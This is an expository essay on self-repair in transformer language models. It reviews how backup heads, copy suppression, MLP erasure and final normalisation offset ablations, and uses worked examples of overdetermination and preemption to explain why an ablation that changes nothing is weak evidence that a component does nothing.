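To check that the name movers cause this, McDougall and colleagues changed only the input that the two heads receive from them, replacing it with activations from prompts containing unrelated names. The heads normally attend much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the edit, the average difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Their preference for "Mary" therefore comes almost entirely from the name movers.

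McDougall and colleagues then ablated the name movers and divided the increase in the two heads' contributions by the total increase across later components. The two heads accounted for 39% of the repair. This helps explain why heads outside the group of eight backups provided so much of the compensation that Gong and colleagues measured.

Copy suppression is also subject to self-repair. When head 10.7 suppresses a token, head 11.10 receives a weaker prediction of that token and suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction stronger, so 11.10 suppresses it more. A researcher who ablates 10.7 alone will therefore underestimate how much 10.7 suppresses the token.

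This account is incomplete. As with the backup heads, the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" explains only some of the effect on attention. For the negative heads, the rest of the output has a slightly larger effect than that part. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models trained without dropout, but they didn't work out the mechanism in those models in as much detail.

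### Erasure by MLP neurons

MLP layers can also cancel part of what earlier components wrote, which researchers call erasure. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, leaving a net increase of 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The early component's direct effect was x, so self-repair is 0.7x.

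The later component makes up for the loss only if it responds to the early one. If a third component drove both, removing the early component, which adds x, would leave the later component's −0.7x in place, and the logit would fall by the full x.

Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11, just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, to find which neurons do the erasing. They selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and examined the neuron that repaired the most on each token. This neuron typically lowered the right answer's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only whole layers would have hidden the erasure.

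A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head's direct effect had been largest, a single neuron in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of that effect. If all 11,008 neurons in the layer had contributed equally to a complete repair, each would have restored less than 0.01%.

The neurons that repair the most usually differ from token to token. Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten for each selected token in Pythia-160M, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. A researcher therefore couldn't prevent this kind of repair by finding a handful of erasure neurons once and removing them in every later experiment.

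Rushing and Nanda suspect that, besides the few neurons with the largest responses, about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change their contributions by amounts that are small individually but not negligible together. Many of these changes cancel out. The top few neurons can even repair more than the whole layer does, because other neurons make the loss worse.

In an intact model, much of the computation works against the predicted token, and an ablation might reduce this opposition. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against it were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin attributes most of this to the way models maintain the residual stream rather than to a rival prediction. We can't infer the amount of repair from this figure, because only opposition that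 depends on the ablated component can produce repair.

The opposition between neighbouring layers in Llama 3 and other recent models also seems to come mainly from MLPs. Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP outputs oppose both the attention output just before them and the previous layer's MLP output, while attention outputs tend to reinforce one another. Where this opposition occurs, a layer cancels some parts of the previous layer's output almost completely and strengthens others.

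### The final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation could make up for a considerable part of the loss even if the outputs of all later heads and MLPs stayed fixed. They had expected those heads and MLPs to explain nearly all self-repair.

Let S be the scale by which the model divides the residual stream in the normal run, and S′ the scale after the ablation. Consider a head with no components after it. Ablating the head changes the sum by the change in its own direct effect, ΔDE, and the model now divides by S′ instead of S:

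new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then:

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The normalisation makes up for the other 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect, by dividing what was left by a smaller number.

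A slightly larger change in scale can hide the loss entirely. Rushing and Nanda report that zeroing a head in the last layer can shrink the residual stream by around 5%. In the example, the sum would fall from 10 to 9.5, and dividing by a 5% smaller scale would bring it back to 10.

Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream. Components often write in similar directions, so a head's output tends to point partly the same way as the rest of the stream, while the output substituted for it usually doesn't. The effect should be strongest where the head strongly supports the right token, since other components are probably supporting that token too.

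Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. S was larger than S′ on 90.7% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising it.

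How much this route matters depends on what the researcher measures. The normalisation multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the amount it adds to a logit or a logit margin is proportional to its size. When S/S′ is 1.02, it adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only about 0.07 to GPT-2 small's margin of 3.56 on the IOI task.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. This figure is rough because they used only the tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and they counted any repair below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%. Without these choices, the averages were too extreme to interpret. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation repairs the whole loss on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

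They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which differs from a share of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the network restores 0.5, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, or 60% of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues, who argue that opposition is a fixed coefficient in the intact model, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation.

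Researchers can remove this kind of repair by holding the scale at its normal value. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this for methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients instead of ablating it. These methods also underestimate a component's importance if the gradient includes the change in scale.

### How much each route restores

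Gupta and colleagues measured the routes together on the IOI task. They ablated what they call retrieval heads, which do much the same job as the name movers, and divided the result as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed from the margin, and H is how much the margin fell. R is the part of the margin restored because copy-suppression heads subtracted less. B is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

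In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten retrieval heads with the largest contributions produced 0.97 logits of repair. The copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model, so they could supply little more. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more retrieval heads, the other heads and MLPs restored at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads.

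They saw the same limit when they removed the first ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M one at a time. The response of the other components grew while copy suppression shrank, and by the tenth head there was almost no suppression left to release.

Gupta and colleagues also used path cuts to find out what the later heads respond to. A path cut removes the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, but leaves it in place for the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads still subtracted less after the cut, so they seem to respond directly to the retrieval heads. The backup heads don't seem to, because they contributed more after a full ablation but about the same or slightly less after the cut.

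In the Pythia models, removing the name movers' direct influence on the backup heads wasn't enough to produce the backup response, which may depend on changes elsewhere in the network. This result doesn't fit easily with the simplest reading of McDougall and colleagues' analysis, in which the name movers directly hold back the backup heads. The weights of GPT-2 small do show that such an influence is possible in that model.

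The mix of routes varies greatly with model size. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations so that each Pythia model lost a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits, then tested them on 2,000 new prompts:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Restored by copy-suppression heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs | Restored by normalisation | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
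| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

(A negative fall means that the margin rose.)

The three smaller models did slightly better without the retrieval heads, but for different reasons. Copy suppression accounts for about two thirds of the repair in the 410M model and none of it in the 1B model, where other heads more than made up for the loss. In the three largest models, no route restored much, and more than half of the loss reached the output. The column for other heads counts any increase in their contributions, so it may include heads that subtracted less as well as heads that copied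 more.

The difference arises partly because the larger models have less copy suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin in the intact 410M model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models build up too much support for the right name in their middle layers and then correct it. The evidence for this is mixed, because the excess appears when they compare the right name with the wrong one but disappears when they compare it with the average of all other tokens.

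The larger models still have backup heads that help. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation in the 12B model while holding 34 responding heads at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. These heads had therefore prevented a further drop of about 0.3 logits, even though the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. Some heads may have changed in ways that made the loss worse and offset most of the benefit, but Gupta and colleagues haven't tested this.

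Repair can happen even when heads are only degraded, not removed. When Gupta and colleagues used deliberately poor settings to reduce the precision of ten retrieval heads' weights in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. With better settings, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model. There was a similar rise in OPT, another model family.

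On this task, a null result from a small model is particularly weak evidence that a head contributed little. The same trend may not hold for other tasks.

### A second mechanism or a side effect

Of the four routes, only copying by later heads involves a second mechanism for the task. These backup heads find the name and write it to the output, so they can supply the answer when the original heads are removed.

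Copy suppression and erasure are also learned mechanisms, but they don't produce the answer. They reduce the measured effect of an ablation because the model subtracts less when there is less to subtract from. In the example with x and −0.7x, the two components together added 0.3x before the ablation and nothing after it. The ablation correctly measured their combined contribution but understated the first component's. If no other component supported the answer, reducing the suppression couldn't restore it.

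Normalisation can make a drop in the right answer's logit look smaller, but this is a side effect of arithmetic. It multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so it can't change which token has the highest one.

When Rushing and Nanda first saw self-repair, they assumed that models had mechanisms whose purpose was repair. The normalisation result made them more cautious, since ablation puts a network into states that it may never reach on real input. They think more of what researchers call self-repair may be a by-product of this kind.

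## Was the compensation there before the ablation?

In copy suppression and erasure, the later component applies the same rule before and after the ablation. It subtracts less afterwards because there is less to subtract from. This can look like a response to damage, and researchers often describe self-repair that way, saying that another head "takes over" when they remove one.

A single ablation can't show whether a later head compensates gradually as an earlier head's signal weakens or only once that signal is gone. Suppose the later head contributes 0.2 logits in the intact model and 0.8 after a researcher removes the earlier head. Removing only half of the signal would distinguish the two cases. The later head would contribute 0.5 logits if its contribution rises in proportion to the lost signal, but still 0.2 if it rises only after a total loss.

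Ahmad and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and concluded that compensation is a fixed coefficient, already at work in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals it. Ablation understates the earlier component's contribution whether or not they are right, so the question matters little for interpreting a null result. It matters more for learning whether the model has a second way of doing the task, or whether we could find the compensation without removing anything.

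### Ablation as a dose

The method uses pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false version of it. The midpoint, 2, favours neither answer. Any value that a researcher puts in the neuron's place then has a dose:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − value) / (partner's activation − normal activation)

On the true statement, the normal value of 3 gives 2 × (2 − 3) / (1 − 3) = +1. The midpoint value of 2 gives 0, which removes the difference between the two answers. The partner's value of 1 gives −1, the full signal for the opposite answer.

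Every ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Zeroing this neuron gives a dose of −2, which pushes towards "false" harder than the false statement does. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the prompts are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 on a single pair whose two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues measured the dose from mean ablation of name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, and it fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the prompt pairs.

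They propose that the contribution of a later unit follows a straight line within that range:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the earlier signal is neutral, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the signal changes that contribution. A unit with positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay, while a unit with negative γ works against the signal and is called a counterweight. When the signal weakens, a counterweight's contribution to the right answer rises even though γ stays the same.

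### The true-or-false experiment

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models to judge whether statements were true or false. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The true statements came from a published collection of about 1,200 facts, and the researchers made each false one by swapping in another answer of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs.

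In each model, a core of one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the opposite statement removed between 53% and 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict.

They then looked for later units that might respond, choosing those whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false", "wrong" or "genuine". They fixed the list before changing any doses. Most of the units were single MLP neurons, and the rest were single directions in the output of a head or an MLP layer.

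To measure a unit's contribution, they set the core to a given dose and replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where the core received the mirror-image dose. The contribution is how much this replacement lowered the margin. If the margin rose, the contribution is negative, which means the unit had been working against the right verdict.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral, number 8,773, promotes the word "false". Its fitted line is:

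contribution = −0.393 − 0.398 × dose

In the normal run this gives −0.79, so the neuron works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it gives −0.39. A researcher who had only removed the core's signal would have seen the contribution rise by 0.40 and might have called the neuron a backup, even though it still worked against the right verdict. At a dose of −1 the line gives almost exactly zero. The measured contributions were close to the line, at about −0.76 in the normal run and +0.04 at a dose of −1.

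### What they found

The core could influence 81 of the units, and 68 of these had a slope reliably different from zero. Those 68 consisted of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but to include a unit they tested only whether its slope differed from zero, not whether its response was linear.

They tested separately whether the responses were linear. They fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment again at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Beyond −1, most responses flattened and the lines no longer fitted.

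Some of the effects were large. When Gemma's core was set to the opposite answer, one later neuron restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones.

The weights also partly predicted which units would respond. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This is evidence that the slope reflects a connection in the trained network rather than something the intervention created. But the alignment doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the size of a unit's normal contribution about as well as it predicts the slope.

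Ahmad and colleagues also checked the final normalisation, to which Rushing and Nanda attribute a considerable share of self-repair. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in three of the most responsive units, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why all three units switched from opposition to support at large enough doses. The two findings are compatible because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in another activation doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

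### The name task again

The second test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and varied their output between prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them responded reliably and roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

Head 10.7, which does copy suppression, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. Two of the remaining three heads barely responded, and the third, 11.10, had a curved response. The curve straightened when the researchers also controlled 10.7, which suggests that 11.10 had mainly been reacting to 10.7.

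Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, also found a gradual effect in this task. They measured interaction, which is how much the effect of changing one head depends on the state of the rest of the network. As they moved the outputs of six heads step by step from their normal values to values from another prompt, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also proved that there would be no interaction if the later layers as a whole responded linearly. Because they did find interaction, Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines can describe only particular units over a limited range.

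### Does a straight line rule out a backup?

There is good evidence that the units Ahmad and colleagues measured do not act as switches within the range of doses they used. If a unit had not responded until most of the signal was gone, its responses at the intermediate doses would have been far from the fitted line. But the doses of +½ and −½ lie between the ones used to fit the line, so predicting the responses to them is a fairly easy test. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements and using a curve both predicted these responses better than the fitted line did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the response is smooth than that it is linear.

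A more serious problem is that the dose experiment never removes the core's whole output. At a dose of 0, the name movers' output is halfway between their outputs for "Mary" and "John", so it keeps whatever those two outputs have in common. If the name movers also signal that some name has been copied, as Rushing and Nanda speculate, that signal would remain at every dose, and a backup that turns on only when that signal disappears would never turn on.

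Head 10.6 may be an example. When Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, its contribution to the margin tripled. In the dose experiment, its slope was −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The two studies used different prompts and measured contributions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits with the path-cut results, in which losing the retrieval heads' direct influence did not seem to be enough to trigger the backup heads.

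Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component could have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only under ablation. They call this genuine gating and say that nothing in their work rules it out. In Mistral, they found that small disturbances to both core neurons together changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each neuron separately. They attribute this to the undisturbed neuron still carrying part of the signal when only one is disturbed. But a backup that starts only when both neurons fail could produce the same pattern.

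The choice of units limits the conclusion as well. All the true-or-false results come from one task, one answer position, and units with readable vocabulary. A head that gathers information for later components without writing words like "true" would not have been on the list. For the same reason, we can infer little about networks in general from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays.

### Releasing opposition or taking over

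A unit can support the right answer in the intact model and still have a negative slope, as long as it supports the answer more when the core weakens. So even a perfectly straight line wouldn't show that a unit only opposes the answer. The word "counterweight" is a little misleading, because it describes a unit's relation to the core's signal. Name mover 10.0 is a counterweight by this definition, although its function is to copy the right name.

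Two Mistral neurons from Ahmad and colleagues' results show the difference. The values below come from their fitted lines:

| Dose of the core's signal | Layer 31, neuron 8,773 | Layer 24, neuron 4,907 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal run) | −0.79 | +0.002 |
| 0 (no difference between answers) | −0.39 | +0.095 |
| −1 (opposite answer) | +0.005 | +0.188 |

When the core's signal is removed, the first neuron stops opposing the verdict. The second, which contributes almost nothing in the normal run, starts supporting the right verdict, as we would expect of a backup. But even in the intact model, the second neuron gets information about the verdict by some other route, and the core's influence cancels the effect.

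Whether the later component follows the same rule before and after the ablation is a separate question from whether it can supply the answer itself. The backup name movers may follow a fixed rule, but they can also supply the answer, since they copy names in other text when nothing is ablated.

Ahmad and colleagues are therefore probably right that much of the compensation doesn't require a network to detect damage. Their evidence is strongest for neurons that write against a verdict and for copy suppression. It's weaker for the seven heads they label as backups, whose slopes in the dose experiment added up to about −0.32, compared with −0.89 for head 10.7 alone. But when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, the backup heads supplied nearly half of the compensation. These results don't show that all self-repair is the release of existing opposition.

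### Why would training produce compensation?

The connections behind compensation seem to develop while a model is learning to predict text. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning. Patrawala and colleagues examined saved copies of OLMo 7B from different stages of training. At 5% of training, they found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers. By 21%, it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it later grew stronger and spread to more layers. The architecture alone therefore can't be the cause, but these results don't explain why training produces such connections.

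**Dropout.** "Interpretability in the Wild" suggested that dropout might have caused the backup heads. This is a natural idea, because a network that relied on a single head would do badly in training whenever that head's output was missing.

McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla model shows that dropout isn't necessary for backups. They say this disproves the hypothesis, but dropout could still have increased the number of backups in GPT-2. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in dropout, which none of these studies did.

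Dropout is an even worse explanation for opposition between layers. Patrawala and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and Phi, the two model families without this opposition, are both designed with dropout, and tentatively suggest that this may be why the opposition is missing. If so, dropout might encourage one kind of compensation and discourage another.

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model should be robust to losing a layer, since this never happens in normal use and the spare capacity seems to waste parameters. They suggest that a weight update may occasionally damage a component during training. A network with backups would lose less performance while the component recovered, so training might favour backups even without dropout.

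They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. It would explain why the effect appears in a model trained without dropout, but they don't report any components breaking during training or backups forming afterwards. They also mention an alternative that others have suggested, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, but they don't develop it.

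The compensation is also less puzzling if Ahmad and colleagues are even partly right. A neuron that opposes the core in every normal run isn't an idle backup. It may be useful for something else, in which case training needn't have prepared the network for failures.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that models perform iterative inference, where the residual stream holds an estimate of the final output and each layer tends to reduce the error in that estimate. If an earlier component doesn't correct an error, a later one still can. Self-repair would then be a consequence of how the model normally works.

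This is compatible with a fixed coefficient. Suppose a layer aims for a logit of 5 and always closes half the gap. If earlier layers supply 4, it adds 0.5 and the result is 4.5. If an ablation reduces their contribution to 2, the layer adds 1.5 and the result is 3.5. The loss has shrunk from 2 to 1, and the layer has followed the same rule throughout:

layer's contribution = 2.5 − 0.5 × input

This is a straight line with a negative slope, like a counterweight's. A researcher couldn't tell from the slope alone whether the layer was correcting a guess or merely opposing a signal.

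Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Models build up their predictions gradually and remain fairly accurate without their final layer. Heads in different layers can also do the same job, as the name movers and backup heads do. Patrawala and colleagues suggest a related process, in which one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add the candidates "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. In long documents, they found that the number of cases of strong opposition between neighbouring layers rose by about one per token for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text, which is consistent with layers using context to remove candidates. But they did not test the idea directly.

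There is also evidence against iterative inference as a general account. The IOI circuit works in a fixed order, with its name movers depending on the output of the S-inhibition heads, so not every later layer could redo the sequence. Rushing and Nanda concede that some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several layers to work on in turn. They also found heads that contribute more when they receive their own output, whereas an error-correcting head should contribute less. A layer can cancel part of the previous layer's output without bringing the prediction closer to the right token, so opposition between layers isn't necessarily error correction.

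An ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and training does not select for sensible behaviour in that state. Self-repair that follows may therefore be a by-product of the unnatural activations. The final normalisation is the clearest case, and it led Rushing and Nanda to suspect that other kinds of self-repair are by-products too.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues saw opposition between layers without changing anything in the model. Ahmad and colleagues changed the core, but at doses between −1 and +1 they kept its activation between two values that real statements produce. The combination was still unnatural, because the core carried evidence for one answer while the rest of the network processed a statement with the opposite answer.

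Compensation can also be a by-product of a mechanism that is useful in normal runs. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, which is enough to explain why the model has this form of self-repair. The same may be true of the neurons that oppose the verdict in the true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues don't establish what those neurons are for.

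## Why is "nothing changed" weak evidence that no mechanism exists?

The argument from a null result relies on the false premise that removing a component would harm any behaviour it produces. We can see how this premise fails in the three models below, which are small enough to work out by hand. Each has a component a that outputs 1, and setting a to 0 leaves the final output unchanged.

### Three models in which removing a changes nothing

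Overdetermination means that two or more causes act at once, and each would be enough alone. A network can do this with a ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Let a = 1 and b = 1, and let:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

In the intact model, 1 − a − b is −1. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the output is 1. If we remove a, the sum is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the output is still 1. The same happens if we remove b. If we remove both, the sum is 1 and the output falls to 0.

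Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built this model as a one-layer transformer, with two attention heads serving as a and b. They then ran three automatic circuit-finding methods on it, using ordinary ablation. The first, a greedy search, tests each connection in turn and permanently removes it if doing so causes little harm. It discarded whichever head it tested first, which made the other indispensable, so it reported only one head. The second method learns which connections to keep. It also found only one head, and which one depended on its starting values. The third, which estimates effects from gradients, found neither. The two heads do exactly the same thing, so any result that treats one as essential and the other as irrelevant is wrong.

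In preemption, one cause acts and keeps a second, sufficient cause from acting. Let the input u be 1, and let:

a = u

b = ReLU(u − a)

output = a + b

In the intact model, a is 1, b is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the output is 1, all of which comes from a. If we remove a, b becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and the output is still 1. Removing b alone changes nothing because b was already 0. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

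In cancellation, a later component subtracts exactly what a adds. To give this model some behaviour to measure, let another component, d, always supply 1:

a = 1, d = 1, c = −a

output = d + a + c

The intact output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we remove a, then c becomes 0 and the output is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If we remove c alone, the output rises to 2.

| Model | Intact | Without a | Without the other component (b or c) | Without both |
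|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancellation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rows for overdetermination and preemption are identical, so a researcher who ran every ablation of a and b but recorded only the output could not tell the two models apart. The models differ in b, which is 1 with or without a in the overdetermination model but rises from 0 to 1 in the preemption model when we remove a.

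A null result can therefore occur without self-repair. In the overdetermination model, no component responds to the ablation, so a researcher who looked for a response would find none and might take this as further evidence that component a does nothing.

The premise is false in the preemption model, where a produces the whole output. It's also false in the overdetermination model, if we accept that a and b both produce the output. In the cancellation model, d supplies the output and c removes what a adds, so the null result correctly suggests that the model doesn't need a. But a still contributes, since it adds 1 to the sum and determines what c does.

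### Dependence and causation

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to define causation. The best-known attempt is David Lewis's 1973 theory, which builds on the idea that a cause makes a difference to what happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that an event e causally depends on an event c if e would occur if c did, and would not occur if c did not. When both events have happened, only the second condition is in doubt. An ablation tests this condition by showing whether the behaviour still occurs without the component.

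Lewis thought that dependence was enough for causation but not necessary for it. Suppose two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and holds fire, and A's shot kills the dictator. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death doesn't depend on A's shot. But A's shot still caused it. The preemption model has the same structure, with a as the assassin who fires and b as the one who holds back.

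Lewis's solution was to define causation as a chain of dependence. The bullet in mid-air depends on A's action. The death depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then B has already decided not to shoot. So there is a chain from A to the death, but none from B.

We can do the same with the network. If we delete a's contribution from the final sum after b has read its input and produced 0, the output falls to 0. This drop is a's direct effect, and it is like the difference made by the bullet in flight. Plain ablation measures the total effect, which is like the difference made by A's decision to shoot.

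The chain doesn't help with overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so the shattering depends on neither throw, yet it seems wrong to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Lewis set such cases aside because people have no clear judgements about them, but that doesn't help a researcher who has to decide whether a component belongs in a circuit.

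The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of a cause handles both cases. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) explains that it allows several variables to be a cause together. A set of variables causes an outcome if changing them would prevent the outcome, possibly while we hold some other variables at their actual values, and if no smaller set meets this condition. In the overdetermination model, a and b are a cause together. In the preemption model, a alone is a cause, because the output falls to 0 if we remove a and hold b at its actual value of 0.

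Cancellation is a problem for both definitions. The value of c depends on a, and the output depends on c, because without c the output would be 2. Lewis's chain therefore runs from a to the output, and a counts as a cause of the output being 1. Mueller discusses another of Hall's examples with this structure, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be strange to say the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

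Halpern's definition also counts a as a cause of the output being at least 1, because removing a while holding c at −1 gives 0. But a doesn't explain the output in any useful sense, since the model would have produced 1 with neither a nor c. So a large direct effect can also mislead us if we take it as proof that a component is responsible for the final answer.

Whether an act counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives we consider. In Dyrkolbotn's main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's definition, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given him nothing, but she is if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn objects that the status of Jane's act shouldn't depend on what else Julie might have done.

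Ablation has a similar problem, because the researcher chooses the replacement value. In the overdetermination formula with a = 0.5 and b = 1, replacing b with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. But if b's average over other inputs is 0.5 and the researcher uses mean ablation, the output stays at 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, and b seems not to matter.

Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how a test of simple dependence could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but says the test "does not recognise enough causes". The same is broadly true of ablation, although ablation can also harm performance because the replacement value puts wrong information into later components.

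### When ablation finds the primary component

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take the counterfactual theory of causation for granted and so systematically miss redundant causes. Backup heads and the hydra effect are examples of preemption, and Mueller writes that simple ablation would discover the preempting cause in such cases but not the backup. In the preemption model above, ablation discovers neither. Mueller's remark is true only if the backup makes up for part of the loss. Let r be the share that it restores:

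b = r × ReLU(u − a)

Without a, the output is now r. If r is 0.7, the output falls from 1 to 0.7, so the researcher notices a but underestimates its contribution by 70%. If r is 1, the output doesn't change.

Since measured repair is usually partial, Mueller is probably right about many real cases. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the output of head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, with its output from a prompt with unrelated names lowered the logit margin by 0.29 on average. Inserting the head's normal output into a run on such a prompt raised the margin by 2.58. The head ranks first of 144 by the effect of insertion but twelfth by the effect of replacement. Ablation detects it, but a researcher who kept only the top ten heads ranked by ablation would leave it out.

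Once researchers find one component of a redundant group, they can find the others much more easily by removing it and looking for components that become more important. The backup heads were found this way. With overdetermination, or with preemption and complete compensation, no single ablation reveals that first component. Mueller concludes that researchers may have to search over sets of components, which quickly becomes impractical as the sets grow.

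### A backup that looks exactly like an unused component

Other measurements of the intact model might fill the gap. In the preemption model, for example, we can detect b from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when we slightly change a component's activation. Since the output is a + b, raising b would raise the output, whereas changing an unused component would have no effect.

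Gong and colleagues' proof that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component shows why this doesn't always work. It uses a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1. The logits are:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is what the mechanism adds to the logits, and q is 1 when the primary components are in place and 0 when the researcher removes them. The irrelevant component n doesn't appear in the formula.

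In the intact model q is 1, so (1 − q) × b is 0 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. The gradients for b, (1 − q) × w, and for n are both 0. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score that depends only on these three measurements gives them the same value.

If we remove the primary components, q becomes 0 and the bracket equals b, which is 1. The logits don't change, but they now depend entirely on b. Removing b as well takes away w, while removing n still does nothing.

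The result applies to the primary path as well as the backup. The bracket equals q + b − q × b, which treats q and b the same way, so the primary path also has a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0. The model in the proof is closer to the two rocks than to the two assassins, because b is active throughout but makes no difference while q is 1.

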